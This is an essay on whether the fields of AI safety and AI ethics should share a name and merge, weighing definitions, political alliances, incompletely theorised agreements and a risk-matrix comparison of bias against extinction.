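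Researchers on the two kinds of harm can share problems without sharing a name, but some philosophers think the name matters too. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By this definition, research on biased hiring systems is as much AI safety as research on runaway agents. They argue that a field's boundaries affect who collaborates, which projects get money, and which experts governments consult.

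They compare their definition with two narrower ones. One limits AI safety to catastrophes that future systems might cause. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for ways aircraft or power stations might fail. They judge each definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether adopting it would help reduce harm.

The catastrophic definition does badly on the first test. Much of what everyone calls AI safety consists of experiments on present models, and techniques such as interpretability work the same way whether the harm is large or small. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that language models can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in their training text. The two do share that origin, but O'Brien and colleagues found reason to think that filtering that text works much better on dangerous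 knowledge than on abuse. The engineering definition fails because it would exclude philosophical work on why a capable machine might seek power, and that work helped to found the field.

Their argument on the second test is weaker, because adopting a broad definition doesn't make anyone choose projects well. They imagine a community that follows the broad definition and chooses projects solely by how much harm each would prevent, which naturally does better than a community that rules out some good projects in advance. But funders could call everything AI safety and still give the money to their friends, and a narrow institute could be excellent at its own job while another institute handled the rest.

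Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, that companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should support projects that don't claim to reduce catastrophic risk. Some people fear that catastrophes would then lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it wouldn't prevent more, so their reply may not reassure people who worry about extinction.

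Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition has a less obvious drawback for ethics researchers, because much of AI ethics isn't about reducing harm. They put many questions about power and legitimacy outside AI safety, and say that accountability mainly serves justice for people whom a system has already harmed. Suppose a welfare office uses software that is slightly more accurate than its staff, but nobody can question the decisions. The software might reduce harm overall, but many ethics researchers would still object to it. If the fields merged under the name "AI safety", the new field would include these researchers' work on biased decisions but exclude part of their reason for doing it.

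A second argument for breadth is that safety research already covers much more than extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, that they had found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify what it sees. Few papers discussed extinction. They warn that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

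The review shows that engineers do plenty of safety work without thinking about extinction. It's less convincing about the community that calls itself AI safety, because it searched for AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data. It also left out online forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Discrimination isn't one of its eight categories of risk, so the "everyone" in its title seems to include robotics engineers more readily than people who study racism in hiring software.

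### Refusals from both sides

In March 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini had generated historically false pictures, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) collected objections to the broad use of the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different projects that need different names. He argued that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. He also guessed that bias researchers were trying to broaden every term for work on preventing extinction in order to stop that work.

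The guess is hard to test, and it doesn't fit Harding and Kirk-Giannini or *AI Safety for Everyone*, since both support continued research on catastrophes. The argument about names is better, because someone who hears that a model has passed its safety tests needs to know whether the testers looked for racism, advice on making weapons or attempts to escape. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made much the same point when he advised people worried about deepfakes to say "deepfakes".

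Albergotti's own objection is about institutions. He imagines the American agency for workplace safety also having to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. It would probably do all of this badly. But a field can share a name and still divide its work, as medicine does between dentists and brain surgeons. A broad name becomes a problem only if people infer from it that one team should do everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini come close to this inference when they argue against separate teams in companies.

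One person at a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI worried that including subjects such as content moderation under "safety" would make the term sound like what conservatives call "woke AI". The American government later dropped fairness from its AI institute's work and "safety" from the institute's name, which fits that worry. But Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, even though that institute had concentrated on advanced systems from the start, so a narrow definition may not have offered much protection.

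Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the critics had the history backwards. In her account, academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always used "safety" broadly, and the British government was trying to narrow it. Albergotti writes instead that for most of the previous decade the term was used mainly by a small group worried about catastrophe. Both may be right about different groups, but how a word was first used doesn't settle what it should mean now.

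Emily Bender objects from the ethics side. In her 2023 post *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, she denies that AI ethics and AI safety were ever one community that could split. If she is right, "reunification" is the wrong word for a merger. Ethics researchers would be joining a newer group, and taking its name, though many of them reject its central concern.

Roytburg and Miller use the word "schism", but their data begin in 2020, so they can't show that the fields were once united. Their historical sketch supports Bender. They trace safety to philosophers who wrote about superintelligence, and ethics to critical theory and the social study of technology. But two fields can decide to merge without a common past, just as biochemistry didn't need biologists and chemists to have been one profession before.

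The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has tried to avoid choosing between the names by using both, and it holds a conference for researchers from either side. Roytburg and Miller observe that even there, the call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like joint tracks with reviewers from both fields, and tests that require a model both to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. Such a test should report the two results separately, because a model with racist outputs could still get a good average if it were hard to hack.

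### A research field and a political movement

Researchers on the two kinds of harm can share a conference even if campaigners work separately, because a movement has to choose its allies as well as its subject. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes several factions, including enthusiasts who want AI to advance as fast as possible and right-wing populists who fear that the AI companies President Trump supports could damage the economy. Some of those populists might back a campaign to restrain AI companies but leave if they also had to fight algorithmic bias.

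In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht suggests that safety advocates divide up the work, so that some could appeal to people who care about crime and security while others form alliances over jobs. This is nearly the opposite of uniting under a single name. It might win more support, but allies who learned that other groups had heard a different pitch could feel misled.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement has deliberately kept the public out, preferring long blog posts and private meetings with policymakers, and may have to give up some control over its message. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* goes further, regretting that safety people stayed outside the political left. The commenter thinks that joining it would have made them warier of commercial motives and less willing to work for the companies now racing each other.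 The commenter may be right, but also says that many on the left regard AI as a scam, which would have made them unlikely allies for people who think it might take over the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different problem with broad labels in an October 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, on whether the safety movement should be a big tent or a small one. Anthropic's head has suggested that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the case for existential risk and find his wording somewhat exaggerated, but they think the possibility deserves study. They write that computer-security researchers have the right skills to study it but no tradition of modelling catastrophes.

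They dislike the habit of treating such dangers as "AI safety" problems that alignment is supposed to solve. They see AI as amplifying risks the world already faces. On this view, the name affects who is asked to deal with a danger. A government may pay for better-behaved models if it thinks of an AI-assisted epidemic as an AI safety problem, but for vaccines and ventilation if it thinks of it as a public health problem. It needs both, and merging AI ethics with AI safety would still leave out epidemiologists.

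### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

The two groups can cooperate without settling any of this. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that researchers on near-term and long-term problems seek an *incompletely theorised agreement*, a term they took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People reach such an agreement when they accept the same decision for different reasons and leave their deeper disagreements unresolved. For example, the philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights in the late 1940s, on condition that nobody asked them why.

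A legal right of access for outside auditors would suit this approach because it would help people looking for either discrimination or deception. Neither side would have to persuade the other about how likely extinction is or rename its field.

The agreement becomes fragile when someone has to apply it. Suppose the law passes and the auditors can examine only 20 systems a year. One side will want 20 hiring tools and the other will want the 20 most capable agents, so they will have to discuss their reasons after all. They could reduce the conflict by writing a split into the law, such as ten of each, but they would need to do so before either side knew who would run the agency.

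On some policies, the two groups disagree about what should be done. Many ethics researchers want companies to let anyone download their models, as a check on corporate power, while many safety researchers want limits because users can remove the safeguards. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier paper by Narayanan and Kapoor of AI Snake Oil, argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with safety researchers about stronger hospitals and computer defences, but no change of wording would get them to support a ban on advanced models.

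Stix and Maas's proposal is therefore best for measures that both sides already want, such as audits, whistleblower protection and better incident reports. That is a modest use, but campaigners can pursue these measures without waiting for the two fields to merge.

### One scale for every harm

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher wanted the two sides to discuss their priorities more directly. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), they argued that people should be able to consider both kinds of risk at once, and should assess each risk separately from the politics surrounding it. A shared risk matrix would help with this by placing every harm on a grid according to its likelihood and severity.

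A matrix makes vague disagreements explicit. Two people who accuse each other of bad faith may find they agree about how terrible extinction would be, and disagree only about whether its probability is 10% or one in a billion. But a matrix has a serious weakness when used to set priorities, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Probability | People affected | Expected number | Score on a five-point grid |
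|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly refuses benefits | Certain | 100,000 refused | 100,000 | 5 for likelihood × 2 for severity = 10 |
| AI causes extinction | 1% | 8 billion killed | 80 million | 1 for likelihood × 5 for severity = 5 |

By expected numbers, extinction is 800 times as important, even if a refused benefit counts as much as a death. It would remain more important until its probability fell below one in 80,000, or one in 80 million if a thousand refusals were as bad as one death. For people who also count future generations, the threshold could be much lower. On this scale, almost any probability that a safety researcher would take seriously puts extinction ahead of bias.

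The five-point grid gives the opposite result because its severity scale stops at 5. In this example, extinction is 80,000 times as large as the benefits scandal, but its severity score is only two and a half times as high. A committee could therefore put either harm first by choosing the grid's scales, and still appear neutral.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend comparing projects instead of problems, but that can require measuring changes in the risk of extinction more finely than anyone knows how to. Suppose one project would correct half of the wrongful refusals and spare 50,000 people. If a thousand refusals equal one death, that is worth 50 lives. A second project would be worth 8,000 lives if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, but only eight if it reduced the chance by one in a billion. The second project ranks above the first on the larger estimate and below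 it on the smaller one.

The matrix also treats fairness as a quantity that a larger quantity can outweigh. An employer who underpaid women couldn't defend himself by showing that he had spent the savings on fire alarms, even if the alarms saved lives. Many ethics researchers see discrimination this way, as a wrong that people are entitled to have put right. For them, accepting a common scale would mean conceding their main point, that benefits elsewhere can't make up for such a wrong.

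Governments usually avoid comparing unlike harms by giving them separate budgets. They pay for both courts and flood defences without working out how many wrongful convictions are as bad as one deadly flood. A research funder could do the same for bias and loss of control, and use a risk matrix within each budget, where the harms are more alike. Somebody would still have to decide the size of each budget without the matrix.
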